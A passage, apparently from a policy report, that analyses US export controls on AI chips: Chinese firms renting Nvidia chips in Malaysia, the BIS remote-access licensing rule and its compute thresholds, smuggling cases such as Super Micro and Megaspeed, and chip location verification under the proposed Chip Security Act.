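ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is the largest known renter. TechRepublic's *ByteDance’s $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* describes a deal for chips in Malaysia through a foreign cloud company. Nvidia's B300 chips cost about $40,000 each, so $2.5 billion would buy at most 62,500, and probably many fewer, since the money also has to pay for servers and networking. The article links ByteDance's growing spending to TikTok, its Chinese counterpart Douyin, the cloud business Volcano Engine and the company's language models. Some of the chips may therefore be used to recommend videos and others to train models, but outsiders can't tell how many are used for each.

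Alibaba, another Chinese technology company, reportedly used a longer chain of companies. A firm called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data center owned by the Malaysian company YTL, according to a New York Times report cited in Tan's *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026). The site is in Johor, the Malaysian state across the water from Singapore. An inspector there would find a Malaysian building and a tenant called Speedmatrix, and would have to ask further questions to learn about Alibaba.

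Chinese companies were already renting chips in Malaysia by January 2025, when Dylan Patel said on ChinaTalk that much of the country's new capacity was for them. They had a strong reason to rent, because since November 17, 2023, they had needed a license to buy the chips through foreign subsidiaries (Crowell & Moring, 2026). Some may have bought chips without a license after May 2025, when the Trump administration said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and left exporters unsure whether the license requirement still applied. Quartz (2026) cites a Reuters report on whether Chinese companies' subsidiaries in places like Malaysia acquired Nvidia's Blackwell chips this way.

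No public count of the rented chips exists, but the estimate by the Center for Technology and Statecraft cited earlier gives a rough idea. The group thinks that data centers in the United States supply 13 percent of China's remote access to American chips, and that ByteDance accounts for most of this with about 60,000 Blackwells. If those 60,000 made up the whole 13 percent, Chinese companies would be renting this many in other countries:

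60,000 × (87 ÷ 13) ≈ 400,000

At 3.4 kilowatts each, the chips abroad would draw about 1.4 GW. But the group's estimate of ByteDance's American chips ranges from 10,000 to 200,000, so the same calculation gives between 67,000 and 1.3 million chips abroad.

Reporting establishes that big Chinese companies use American chips in Southeast Asia. The evidence is weaker on the scale of this use, and weaker still on what the companies use the chips for, since a rental contract doesn't prove that anyone trained a particular model with them.

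The more serious problem for premise 4 is that almost nobody was trying to stop the renting. Chinese companies got 87 percent of their remote access outside the United States because the chips were available there and American law allowed it. Washington began trying to control foreign data centers only in November, so we can't judge from that record whether it is able to.

### The new license for data centers

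BIS imposed the new requirements through an interim final rule, which takes effect first and invites comments afterwards. Commerce used its powers under a 2018 export control law to issue the 132-page rule without prior notice, according to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. Comments are due by January 19, 2027, so details could still change.

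The main addition is an end-use control in section 744.24 of the export regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if the party doing so has "knowledge" that they are for a foreign data center that will give certain companies a significant volume of computing power. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP), added up across all the chips involved.

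Suppose a Malaysian company has 2,000 H100s in Johor and wants to rent some to a developer in Beijing. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. If the developer rents 600 chips, their total TPP is 9.5 million and the end-use control does not apply. With 1,000 chips, the total is 15.8 million, so the Malaysian company needs a license.

The company can't avoid this by putting 600 chips in Johor and 400 in Thailand if the two sites work as one. BIS adds up the computing power across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. BIS could therefore treat many of a big cloud company's foreign sites as a single data center.

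A license is also required if the developer signs the contract through a subsidiary in Singapore, because the ultimate parent is still in Beijing. Hong Kong counts as part of China. The rule covers indirect access too, so a license is still required when a Singaporean reseller operates between the data center and the developer.

"Knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability, as in the older rule on weapons work, so an exporter who ignores obvious signs that a customer is Chinese can't claim ignorance. BIS expects chip exporters and data centers to investigate any direct or indirect ownership or control of their customers by people in the D:5 countries or Macau. This inquiry covers more than the test for the license. A Chinese investor's 20 percent stake in a Singaporean company should come up in the inquiry but wouldn't by itself make the company's ultimate parent Chinese.

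BIS has also covered the case where the Chinese customer arrives later. If the Malaysian company starts with 600 chips for the Beijing developer, it needs a license to raise this to 1,000 a year later. Export law can treat a change of use within one country as a transfer even if the chips don't move. The license requirement also applies to an owner who bought the chips secondhand and had no part in the original export.

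Data centers that were already above the threshold when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license, not just apply for one. If they keep serving their Chinese customers without a license, they "face future export restrictions".

The license requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social networks use to choose what each customer sees. BIS does not consider these the same threat to national security. The exception is important because ByteDance runs one of the world's largest recommender systems, and the chips that rank videos can train a language model at other times. An operator that can't see what its customers run would have to rely on ByteDance's own account of how it uses the chips.

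When a data center applies for a license, BIS decides case by case. It presumes denial when a Chinese company wants to own chips outside China, so a Chinese developer has a better chance of renting an H100 in Johor than owning one there. BIS may prefer renting because it can stop a rental later, or because it wants room to bargain. The control's effect will depend heavily on how many licenses BIS grants.

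The control covers the chips in entry 3A090, the computers in 4A090, and related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory sold separately. Under the *de minimis* rule, US export law usually doesn't apply to a foreign-made product that contains only a small share of controlled American parts. Morrison Foerster explains that companies can't use this exemption here when anyone in the supply chain knows of a prohibited use, so building an American chip into a Taiwanese server does not exempt it from the control.

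### How much computing fits under the threshold

The figure of 15,800 for an H100 follows from the AI Diffusion Rule, which gave many countries a quota of 790 million TPP. The law firm Perkins Coie equated that with roughly 50,000 high-end GPUs. Dividing the new threshold by the same figure gives:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

At 1.5 kilowatts each, including cooling, 760 H100s need about 1.1 megawatts. If they achieve 40 percent of their peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, then in 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, they perform:

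760 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations

The same chips would need more than ten years for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, a level that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below.

A smaller run can still produce a useful model. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours to train V3, which competed with leading American models when it came out in December 2024. The H800 calculates about as fast as the H100, so 760 of either chip could do the same training in around five months. Training methods have improved since then, so a developer could probably make a better model with the same chips today. The threshold therefore stops Chinese companies from training the largest models without a license, but still lets them train good ones.

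Newer chips have a higher TPP, so fewer of them fit. The GB200 performs about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16 bits, which gives it a TPP of 40,000. The power figures below include cooling.

| | H100 | GB200 |
|---|---|---|
| TPP per chip | 15,800 | 40,000 |
| Chips at the threshold | 760 | 300 |
| Power they need | 1.1 MW | 0.8 MW |
| Chips on a one-gigawatt campus | 670,000 | 355,000 |
| Campus total as a multiple of the threshold | 880 | 1,180 |

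The operator of a gigawatt campus could therefore rent only about a thousandth of its capacity to Chinese customers without a license. ByteDance's $2.5 billion deal in Malaysia would be roughly a hundred times over the threshold even if only half the money went on chips.

The threshold limits a customer's computing power at any moment but not its total computing over time, so a Chinese developer can keep its 760 H100s running for years. It can also rent from several unconnected data centers, each below the threshold. Finishing a run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days would take about 42 such data centers, and connecting them closely enough to train one model would probably make them count as "linked".

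Separate experiments don't need such links. A developer could test 42 different ideas at 42 sites and then train the final model in China on the chips it has there. This would be quite valuable, since final training runs accounted for less than a quarter of research computing spending at the developers Ostrovsky looked at.

Staying below the threshold at every site would also be very inconvenient at the current scale. If Chinese companies really rent about 400,000 Blackwells abroad, they would have to spread them over more than 1,300 unconnected sites. Malaysia, the center of this rental business, has 117 approved data center projects.

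That calculation assumes that BIS adds together the computing power of all the Chinese customers at a site. The introduction to the rule describes the computing power as going to "an entity" in one passage and to "companies" in another. If each customer has its own allowance, ten unrelated Chinese companies could each have 760 H100s at the same site, and they would need only a tenth as many sites. Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on both the threshold and how BIS will add up computing power.

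### Licenses for five countries

BIS also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data center's customers are. It considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

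The requirement does not apply to chips for companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, as long as the exporter or other party moving the chips files reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The exclusion removes only the license requirement based on destination, so an American cloud company in Johor still needs a license to supply a Chinese customer above the threshold.

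Under the rule, Commerce will watch for governments that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, further license requirements or a lower status in the export control system. It may also put companies on the Entity List, BIS's blacklist of foreign organizations, or temporarily ban exports to them.

A third set of changes affects companies that make and package chips. These companies must presume that an advanced chip is a controlled data center chip unless they can show otherwise. BIS has reduced the ways to overcome that presumption when the chip's designer, or the designer's ultimate parent, is in a place to which AI chip exports require a license. Without this change, a Chinese company that could no longer rent Nvidia chips in Singapore might have set up a design firm there and ordered its own chips from TSMC.

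BIS gave shipments already on their way 30 days to arrive under the old rules, with conditions.

### Can BIS find the customers?

Enforcing the data center license is harder than enforcing a ban on shipments, because no goods pass through a port when a data center takes on a new customer. BIS has to find out who is using a site from contracts, payments and network records, and foreign companies that profit from the customer hold most of these. A Chinese developer could set up several companies in Singapore under the names of local owners and have each rent 700 H100s. BIS's rules on indirect access and ultimate parents cover this arrangement, but BIS can apply them only if someone discovers it.

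Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026), an article on a small blog about federal agencies, objects that BIS never establishes how much of the problem needs new license requirements and how much needs better enforcement of existing ones. The objection is stronger for the five-country requirement than for the data center control, because sending chips on from Malaysia to China without a license was already illegal, whereas ByteDance was renting chips legally, so enforcement could not have stopped it.

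Companies will also need help interpreting the rule, and they may not get much. Ten days before it took effect, *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026), a CSIS article, described a Commerce Department that was focusing more on enforcement and engaging less with industry. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may also have trouble answering questions because, according to its own announcement, officials at the National Security Council and the Treasury Department wrote the rule and directed its release. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that this had never happened before with a BIS rule.

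The best reply to these doubts is that BIS has leverage over Nvidia, the supplier. A Malaysian operator that hides a Chinese customer risks losing access to Nvidia's next generation of chips, and Nvidia has far more to lose from a violation than it could earn from one Malaysian operator. Early signs support this. Nanos and colleagues reported that Nvidia halted server shipments and operators tried to sell their chips. Both happened within weeks of the rule, before BIS could have inspected every site or refused a long list of licenses.

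The threat of losing supply is most effective against large companies that expect to buy more chips. A small operator with one building, one Chinese tenant and enough chips for the next four years has much less reason to worry about it. The rule covers many such operators because its threshold is so low that a site with one megawatt of chips can exceed it. BIS could catch most of the rented computing power by focusing on the few dozen largest sites, but small sites could still support a Chinese developer's experiments for a long time.

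### What the rule costs Malaysia

Data centers in Malaysia have attracted nearly $100 billion in investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). In the first nine months of 2026, data centers and cloud computing brought in 123.5 billion ringgit (roughly $30 billion), as Mustaffa reports in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). Projects that depend on Chinese demand for AI are now at risk.

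On November 13, three days before BIS released the text of the rule, banking executives said that about half of the financing deals for upcoming Malaysian data centers had stopped (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). Lenders were reacting to an investigation into chip smuggling and the prospect of new controls, so the license for remote access can't be blamed for the whole slowdown.

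The Malaysian government has chosen to cooperate. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on November 18 that data center operators should comply. The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that the government also asked Washington to explain the licenses and what operators may still do for third parties. It planned to notify all 117 approved projects once it had the official requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026).

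The objection on Malaysia's behalf is that the rule burdens a neutral country because of a dispute between two others. Its companies broke no American law by renting chips to Chinese customers, and now they need a license even to buy chips for Malaysian customers. Bureaucracy Times adds that BIS published no country-by-country evidence for choosing the five countries. That makes it hard for Brazil, for example, to know what it must change to get off the list.

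BIS can reply that its own controls helped the business grow by pushing Chinese demand abroad, so Malaysian investors were betting that Washington would leave the loophole open. But that is a weak answer to a Malaysian company with no Chinese customers, which has to wait for a license when an American competitor next door does not. Based on the earlier Carnegie figures for an American site, a month's delay costs a 100 MW project about $45 million. Malaysia could buy Chinese chips instead, but Huawei makes far too few to replace Nvidia's, and China wants them for domestic use. For the next few years, the five countries have little choice but to accept the terms.

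### Chips already in use and the bill in Congress

Owners of data centers that served Chinese companies before November face an additional legal risk. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of those earlier deployments. BIS could penalize owners for what they did in 2024 if they needed licenses all along; otherwise, they only have to meet the new February deadline.

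Data center owners have a good case that these rentals were legal before the rule. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, Wiley concludes from BIS's 2009 and 2014 cloud opinions that US export controls did not previously bar data centers from giving remote access to customers in places where the chips themselves would have needed a license. BIS itself calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", which suggests that the existing controls did not already cover remote access.

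But BIS could argue that the headquarters rule, which requires a license for chips that are "for" a Chinese company, covers chips that a Malaysian firm buys only because Alibaba has agreed to rent all of them for five years. That arrangement would be harder for the owner to defend than an ordinary cloud service with a few Chinese customers among hundreds.

BIS's guidance of May 2026 did little to settle the matter. Until further notice, it allowed "bona fide operators" of data centers to keep using chips they already had, but the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) points out that BIS never defined the term. An owner who relied on the guidance in June could have trouble proving in December that it was a bona fide operator.

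The 90-day deadline has a related weakness. BIS's authority depends on an export, reexport or transfer, but if the chips arrived in 2024 and the same Chinese customer has used them ever since, there has been no new shipment or change in use. This is probably why BIS threatens such sites with "future export restrictions" rather than treating the continued service as an ordinary violation. That threat matters mainly to companies that want more chips.

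The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate the remote use of chips directly. The bill, H.R. 2683, cleared the House Foreign Affairs Committee by 51 votes to 0 and passed the House on January 12, 2026, according to *Remote Access Security Act*, an article by Introl, a company that installs data center equipment. It was still in a Senate committee in March, and in November the administration used BIS's existing powers over chips without waiting for the bill.

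John Moolenaar, chairman of the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, praised the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) for closing loopholes that China had used for years. However, the rule leaves a loophole open inside the United States. Introl notes that even a Chinese-owned data center there can buy controlled chips, because nobody exports them. If Senator McCormick is right that BIS lacks authority over remote use itself, only new legislation is likely to change that.

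The bill would also give BIS a firmer basis for acting against old rentals and small ones, but it would not make hidden customers easier to find.

### If American companies build abroad

The exclusion for American companies matters most if power shortages push American AI developers overseas. Microsoft could put a gigawatt of chips in Johor, Malaysia, without a license for the destination, and BIS would learn of each delivery from a monthly report. The same project in the United Arab Emirates would need a license. An American company that can't get power in Texas therefore has a new reason to prefer Malaysia, one of the countries where BIS is most worried about diversion.

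A sensible argument for this is that American owners have more to lose in the United States, so their chips are less likely to end up with a forbidden customer. A large cloud company may also face a tighter limit in practice than its local competitors. If BIS treats its foreign data centers as linked, they can together supply Chinese customers with only 760 H100s' worth of computing power without a license, while ten unconnected Malaysian operators could together supply ten times as much.

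The American companies' own demand should also help, because a developer that goes abroad for lack of computing capacity at home will probably use the chips itself. On the rental route, premise 4 is therefore much weaker for an American-owned campus than for a locally owned one that needs tenants. The American-owned campus could still take Chinese customers later, once its owner has moved on to newer chips.

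Under the exclusion, BIS gives up the chance to set conditions in advance. Before any chips arrive, a license allows BIS to require particular security measures, limits on who enters the building or regular inspections. The exclusion requires only reports. It also doesn't limit how much an American company may build, so the five countries could eventually host several gigawatts of American capacity without BIS ever reviewing a site.

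The exclusion may also not cover American developers that rent chips, and many AI companies don't own theirs. It applies to American companies that receive the chips or are their end users. Under BIS's older reasoning, a customer who only uses computing power over a network doesn't receive any chips. If BIS applies that reasoning here, a Malaysian firm that owns a campus in Johor would need a license even if all its users were American.

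## Chips diverted from foreign data centers, and ways to check where they are

Smugglers had probably brought the equivalent of several hundred thousand Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025. This supports premise 4, that capacity abroad is harder to keep from rivals, but the risk depends more on how many companies handle the chips than on how many chips are abroad. A gigawatt campus run by an American hyperscaler adds little risk, but the same chips would add a lot if they were spread among small resellers.

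### How many chips have reached China

The most thorough estimate, in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. (One H100-equivalent is enough hardware to match an H100's speed on 8-bit numbers.) That would be about a third of all the AI compute in China. The 90 percent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million, and at the top of it, smuggled chips would provide most of the country's AI compute.

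Epoch made the estimate in two ways and blended the results. It first added up the chips in indictments and news investigations, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered that figure to account for false or exaggerated allegations, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling, which gave 530,000. The second method estimated sales on the black market inside China. Epoch assumed that 38 to 150 sellers were active in 2024 and multiplied that by the number of chips each might sell in a year. It did the same for 2025 with a wider range and got 700,000.

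The first method depends heavily on the share of smuggling that investigators detect. Epoch's middle value for that share is 25 percent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If 200,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really reached China, the true total would be 250,000 at a detection rate of 80 percent, but 2 million at 10 percent.

Earlier estimates are similar but not independent. The think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips to China in 2024 (range 20,000 to 800,000). Its evidence included 132 listings on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s if the sellers were telling the truth. ChinaTalk used the CNAS figure as the starting point for its own estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, and Epoch modeled its black market calculation on CNAS's.

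Trade records provide a separate check. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents at the price per unit of computing power in the largest smuggling case. Some of the gap could be ordinary servers or bad record-keeping, but its size is about what one would expect if Malaysia were a major smuggling route and Epoch's total were roughly right.

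Epoch's median is about 3 percent of the world's AI compute. By its customs-based estimate, cited earlier, countries other than the United States and China received about 18 percent. If the customs figures count smuggled chips in the country where they first arrived, the share of that compute that went on to China is:

3 ÷ 18 ≈ 17 percent

This share could be anywhere from 7 to 40 percent, depending on the estimate of smuggling. Even 7 percent would be serious diversion if it applied to every new data center abroad.

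### The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases

The largest case concerns servers from Super Micro, a California manufacturer that builds Nvidia's chips into its machines. Prosecutors allege a scheme to divert more than $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. They charged three people in March 2026, and on December 8 the US Department of Justice announced charges against a fourth, the Chinese businessman Shuwei Shao (*Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026).

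According to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S'pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026), a co-founder of Super Micro has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial, a former contractor pleaded guilty in October, and Shao and a former sales manager are fugitives. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro itself, which blames "three rogue individuals". Epoch AI notes that the March indictment valued servers that arrived in China in April and May 2025 at $510 million. The $2.5 billion is therefore not the amount known to have reached China, although prosecutors also alleged that most of the servers in the scheme went there.

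Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, but Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's sites listed only about 86,000. The other 50,000 would equal about 111,000 H100s in computing power. They could have been in storage or at sites that Nvidia had not listed, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none went to China.

The December indictment is the most direct link so far between Megaspeed and smuggling. Prosecutors allege that Shao paid for servers for Megaspeed and its customers and coordinated their shipment to China. They have not charged Megaspeed, which says its business is lawful. Nvidia's Jensen Huang told Congress a week before the indictment that he had seen no evidence of such a diversion. Megaspeed also arranged nearly $12 billion in chip orders for Chinese companies, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited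 in Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026). The orders don't show that the chips went to China, because at the time Chinese companies could legally rent them in Malaysia.

Together, the two cases account for almost 90 percent of the alleged smuggling that Epoch counted. In April, Epoch counted Megaspeed and the unnamed buyer in the Super Micro case separately because it thought they were different companies. Prosecutors have since connected Megaspeed to the Super Micro servers, so some chips may have been counted twice. The cases that have ended in guilty pleas are much smaller. One, involving Hao Global, covers 1,776 H100s.

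Enforcement is also slow. US authorities began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, but prosecutors did not publicly accuse anyone of diverting chips on its behalf until two years later. By then, a chip that reached China in 2024 would have spent the bulk of its most useful years there.

### The amount of compute and the number of hands

Diversion of 17 percent of the chips is hard to imagine at a hyperscaler's campus. A gigawatt site has about 355,000 GB200 chips in more than 4,900 cabinets. Losing 17 percent of the cabinets would leave over 800 empty spaces and cut the site's power use by more than 100 MW. The company would notice a far smaller loss, because its software assigns work to each machine and missing cabinets earn no revenue.

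If 178 small companies owned the same chips, each would have about 2,000, and a sixth of one company's chips would fill fewer than five cabinets. Few outsiders would notice if they disappeared, and the owner may have sold them itself. A dishonest reseller would want to hide the loss, whereas a hyperscaler would want to find chips missing from its campus because it is the victim.

The number of companies that handle a shipment on its way matters too. If each one has the same independent chance *p* of diverting it, the chance that a shipment passing through *n* companies goes astray is:

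1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose *p*, the chance of diversion at each company that handles a shipment, is 2 percent (an invented figure). If four companies handle the shipment instead of one, the chance of diversion rises to 7.8 percent. The expected loss from 100,000 chips then rises from 2,000 to 7,800, about the same as if 400,000 chips had gone through a single company. Adding brokers can therefore do as much harm as quadrupling the amount of compute abroad. In addition, *p* is probably much lower for Microsoft than for an obscure broker.

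The known cases fit this pattern, since all the diversions that Epoch found went through middlemen. But Megaspeed bought more than $4 billion worth of hardware, so a buyer's size alone doesn't make it safe. Chips at a hyperscaler's site are protected because their owner would lose out if they disappeared and would face American courts if it had arranged their disappearance.

If American power shortages lead Amazon to build its own campus in Johor, the amount of compute abroad rises a lot, but the risk of diversion rises only slightly. The risk would rise much more if Amazon's customers turned to dozens of local cloud companies instead. It also changes over a chip's life, because a hyperscaler may sell its old chips after a few years, and the buyers can resell them.

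The November rule on renting may make smuggling more attractive. A Chinese company that could legally rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia had less reason to pay smugglers, who charge roughly one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. Some of the operators now trying to sell their chips will get their highest bid from a Chinese buyer. Similarly, after the United States blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 to China in April 2025, smugglers moved more than $1 billion worth of AI chips there by July, according to the Financial Times.

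### Locating a chip by timing its replies

No signal travels faster than light, so the time a chip takes to reply to a message sets a maximum distance between the chip and the sender. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a private key, a secret code stored inside it, and returns the signed number. The server times the exchange and uses the signature to confirm which chip replied.

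Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers a second. If a server in Singapore gets a reply after 2 milliseconds, the signal has gone there and back, so the greatest possible distance is:

200,000 km/s × 0.002 s ÷ 2 = 200 km

A cautious inspector would use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 kilometers a second, in case part of the route is a radio link. At that speed, a chip that replies in 2 milliseconds is at most 300 kilometers away. It can't be in China, because Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, and a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds.

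A slow reply doesn't prove that a chip is far away, because cables rarely run straight and busy networks add delays. A chip in Johor could sometimes take 20 milliseconds to reply. Extra delay can make a chip look farther away but never closer. The test can therefore confirm that a chip is near a server, but it can't by itself prove that the chip has gone to China. Repeating the test and using several servers helps, because the fastest reply to each server gives the tightest limit on the chip's distance from it.

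The test is only meant to show which country a chip is in. That is easy in Malaysia but harder in Hanoi, which is roughly 150 kilometers from the Chinese border. To rule out China, a server in Hanoi would need a reply from the chip within about 1 millisecond, and ordinary network equipment can use up much of that time. The test also can't detect a move between buildings in Johor or a change of owner.

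The main security weakness is the chip's private key. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that anyone who extracted it could fake the chip's location, and they think chips probably need better protection against tampering. They are concerned about a government with large resources, whereas a broker with 2,000 chips would need to extract 2,000 keys if each chip has its own. The location test could therefore make ordinary smuggling much harder even if it isn't secure enough for a treaty with China.

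A chip that doesn't respond at all is a more common problem. It may be in China, but it may also be broken, disconnected for security reasons or waiting in a warehouse for electricity, as Amazon's chips were in October. The power shortage gives smugglers a better excuse for missing chips. Investigating each unresponsive chip takes staff.

### Inventories and inspections

The cheapest check is to require owners to report the serial numbers and locations of their chips. Owners can lie, so the reports are most useful when officials can compare them with another source. Journalists discovered the gap between Megaspeed's imports and the chips at its sites because they had both import figures and Nvidia's inventory, neither of which would have revealed it alone.

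Inspectors can visit a data center and count its chips. Scher and Thiergart point out that governments could start doing this immediately, without waiting for new chips, as long as the data centers let the inspectors in. But replicas can fool a visual count. In the Super Micro case, the alleged scheme used replica servers to pass US inspections after the real ones had gone to China, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Inspectors could catch this by testing electronically whether each chip can sign a message with its private key, which a replica can't do.

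BIS has too few people to visit every site regularly. It posts export control officers at a small number of American embassies and consulates, and they must check all kinds of controlled goods, not just chips. An officer who only inspected data centers, at two a week, would need more than a year to visit Malaysia's 117 approved projects, and the first results would be out of date by then. If Chinese companies' rented chips were spread over 1,300 small sites, as the threshold in the November rule would require, the same officer would need twelve and a half years to visit them all once.

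Small sites are also harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 MW but may miss smaller ones. A site below that limit could hold around 3,000 of Nvidia's newest chips. They also note that Epoch had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner but had found the buildings for only 15 percent. Epoch was looking only for large sites, so a government could find more, but it is much easier to find out who bought a chip than where it is.

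BIS could make the best use of its officers by sending them to companies that resell chips, miss reports or have unexplained gaps in their inventories, and by checking hyperscalers mainly through their records.

### Finding out who uses a chip

A chip can be where its license says it is and still be training a model for a company in Beijing. To detect this, BIS needs cloud providers to know who their customers are. Banks already have to identify their customers, and a similar rule for cloud companies would cover each customer's real owners, key staff and stated purpose. Ansari considers this feasible in the near term. The main weakness is that a customer turned away by one provider can split its work among several others, which may not share information with each other.

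Cloud companies also keep billing records, which show how many chips a customer used and for how long. These could reveal, for example, a Singaporean start-up with five employees that rents 700 H100s around the clock. Software can also guess the type of work from a machine's power use and network traffic. Ansari cites tests in which it recognized AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers trying to disguise their work. Enforcing the November rule also requires distinguishing language models from the recommender systems it exempts, which is harder than distinguishing AI training from a weather simulation.

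| Check | Establishes where a chip is? | Establishes who uses it? |
|---|---|---|
| Timing signals | Roughly, if the chip replies | No |
| Inventory reports | Only if the owner is honest | No |
| On-site inspection | Yes, on the day of the visit | Only if inspectors also see customer records |
| Customer identity checks | No | Yes, if the provider is honest and thorough |
| Billing records | Only which site served the customer | The account holder and the amount of use |

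### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring some of these checks. In May 2025, a bipartisan group of eight House members introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require chipmakers to add location-verification technology to chips before exporting them, as Reuters reported in *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). As drafted, the act would accept inspections, company attestations or location signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

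As of December 9, 2026, the House had included the bill in the final version of the annual defense bill, and Congress was on track to pass it within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The package includes two other chip bills. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwells for at least 18 months.

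The Chip Security Act's effect will depend on which checks the Commerce Department accepts. If a company can comply by signing a statement, the act will catch careless owners but few dishonest ones. On-site audits would suit data centers that stay offline for security reasons, but they require inspectors. Location signals need the fewest inspectors and are probably the only check that could work at scale for the small resellers that matter most.

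Nvidia has been less negative about location checks than its trade group, the Semiconductor Industry Association. Nvidia has called software-based checks "technically feasible to develop", according to the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill. Representative Bill Foster, a physicist and cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could meet the bill's requirements but put nothing in writing. Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm this. The association opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

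Timing checks on chip location are better described as untested at scale than as infeasible. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that engineers have demonstrated them on H100s, and Alphabet reportedly uses something similar to track its own AI chips across its data centers. However, a demonstration on a few chips doesn't show how many false alarms millions of them would produce. The trade groups want proof that the technology works on a global scale before the law requires it, but that proof would be hard to get without deploying it.

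The security objection is that any new function in a chip gives hackers another way in. It applies most strongly to a remote off switch, which an attacker could use to shut down a whole data center. Foster told Reuters in 2025 that he wanted to keep unlicensed chips from starting, which was his original plan. The later draft that CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* examined did not require a kill switch, and it directed the Commerce Secretary to ensure that the required mechanisms would not create exploitable flaws. A timing check only needs the chip to sign a number and send it back. Without a kill switch, though, a chip found in Shenzhen would keep working, and the United States would have to act against whoever sold it.

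Nvidia worries more about trust. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that the company treats tracking and hidden access as the same commercial problem, because either could make foreign customers suspicious of American chips. A Malaysian bank that expects Washington to ask for more later may not care that a timing check reveals only its chips' rough location. Nvidia could eventually lose sales, although for now Huawei has few chips to offer instead. The trade groups also call the requirements burdensome, but signing an occasional message uses almost no computing power in a data center that is already online. Most of the expense would come from running the servers, protecting the keys and investigating chips that stop replying.

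Location checks would be easiest to introduce at the hyperscalers' campuses, where diversion is least likely. Small operators have more reason to resist them, so BIS would need to require that their existing chips respond to the checks before they could buy new ones. The checks would not recover chips already in China, whose owners have no reason to let them respond.

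## Host governments, stolen models and attacks on sites

An American company that keeps every chip in place at a foreign data center and turns away every Chinese customer still faces three dangers that are smaller or absent in Texas. The host government can make demands that the US government cannot overrule. Employees or spies can copy the model weights. An enemy can attack the site, as Iran did to Amazon's data centers in the Gulf in March 2026.

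Of the three risks, only the theft of model weights would by itself give China something the controls are meant to deny it. A host government would help China only if it passed on chips or computing time, and bombing a data center would help China only by shrinking the American lead.

### The agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia

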